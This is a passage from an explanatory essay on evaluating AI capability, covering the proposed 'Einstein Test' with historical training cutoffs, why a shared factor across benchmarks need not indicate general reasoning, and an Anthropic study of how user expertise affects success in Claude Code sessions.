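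Hassabis proposed the best-known version of the idea, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis calls this kind of trial the Einstein Test and sees it as a way to recognise human-level AI. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy expects language models to fail. Zahavy thinks a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but not arrive at the premises themselves, because there was too little experimental data to suggest them and nothing to deduce them from.

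The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read about these first steps toward general relativity. But if the model failed, the reason might be too little training text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is a small fraction of Inkling's 45 trillion, and a 1911 cutoff would leave even less.

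For machine learning, a better cutoff would be the start of 2017, just before the transformer appeared. Far more digital text exists from before that date than from before 1911. Researchers could give the model a cluster of GPUs and score its designs by their loss, so it could succeed with something quite different from the transformer. The model would have read earlier machine learning papers, so the test would measure whether it could go beyond them by reasoning and experiment.

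### One factor behind many benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. When researchers compare many models on many tests, a single statistical factor usually accounts for much of the variation, as *g* does with people's test scores. This factor can appear even if the models have no general reasoning ability, so finding it does not prove that they have one.

Take four imaginary models, two that their developers trained with little computation and two with a lot:

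| Model | Training computation | History score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 20 | 40 |
| B | Small | 40 | 20 |
| C | Large | 70 | 90 |
| D | Large | 90 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between history and mathematics scores is 0.72. With two tests, one factor can therefore account for (1 + 0.72)/2, or 86%, of the variation. Yet between models of the same size, the one that is better at history is worse at mathematics. The common factor exists only because the large models had more training in both subjects.

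AI models differ greatly in training computation, and more computation usually improves knowledge, coding and mathematics together. Models also have similar training data. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models are all closely related because each has learned from the web, directly or through text that other models wrote. Developers then train them on similar tasks, especially in mathematics and programming.

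Some scoring methods assume that a common ability applies across tests. Epoch AI combines several mathematics benchmarks by giving each model one ability score and each question a difficulty. If a model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of a standard question, the formula gives it an 88% chance of answering correctly. This makes it easy to compare models that took different tests, but it can't show that one ability explains all the answers.

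Researchers could test the reasoning explanation by comparing models trained with the same amount of computation but different data. If a strong general factor remained, shared growth in size could not explain it. The single-subject training studies are some evidence against a single ability, because training on one subject raised some scores and lowered others. An overall score can also hide large differences that matter for research. For example, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of monitoring tasks but 25% of serving-code tasks.

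### When the model writes the code

If models already have programming knowledge and practice, their users may need less of both. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

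Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that particular task on a five-point scale, whether or not they were a programmer. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they specified exactly which accounting rules a script must follow and caught a case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

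Sessions with people rated as novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

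Occupation mattered much less than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Anthropic compared people with different levels of expertise who did similar work of similar value in the same month, so experts did not do better merely by choosing easier kinds of task.

The ratings could still exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look less expert. Another sign was what the user asked Claude to check, and a user who asks for tests both looks more expert and creates the evidence that verified success requires. The gap was smaller on a looser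 measure, at least partial success, which novices reached 77% of the time and more expert users 91% to 92%. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate, and becoming an expert added little more. An able newcomer to machine learning might therefore need a working knowledge of the field to direct an agent well, but not ten years of experience. However, most of the sessions were probably not research, and deep expertise may matter more when nobody knows what a correct result looks like. Anthropic suggests watching whether the gap between novices and experts shrinks with newer models, which would suggest that the models had begun to supply the judgement that users now bring.
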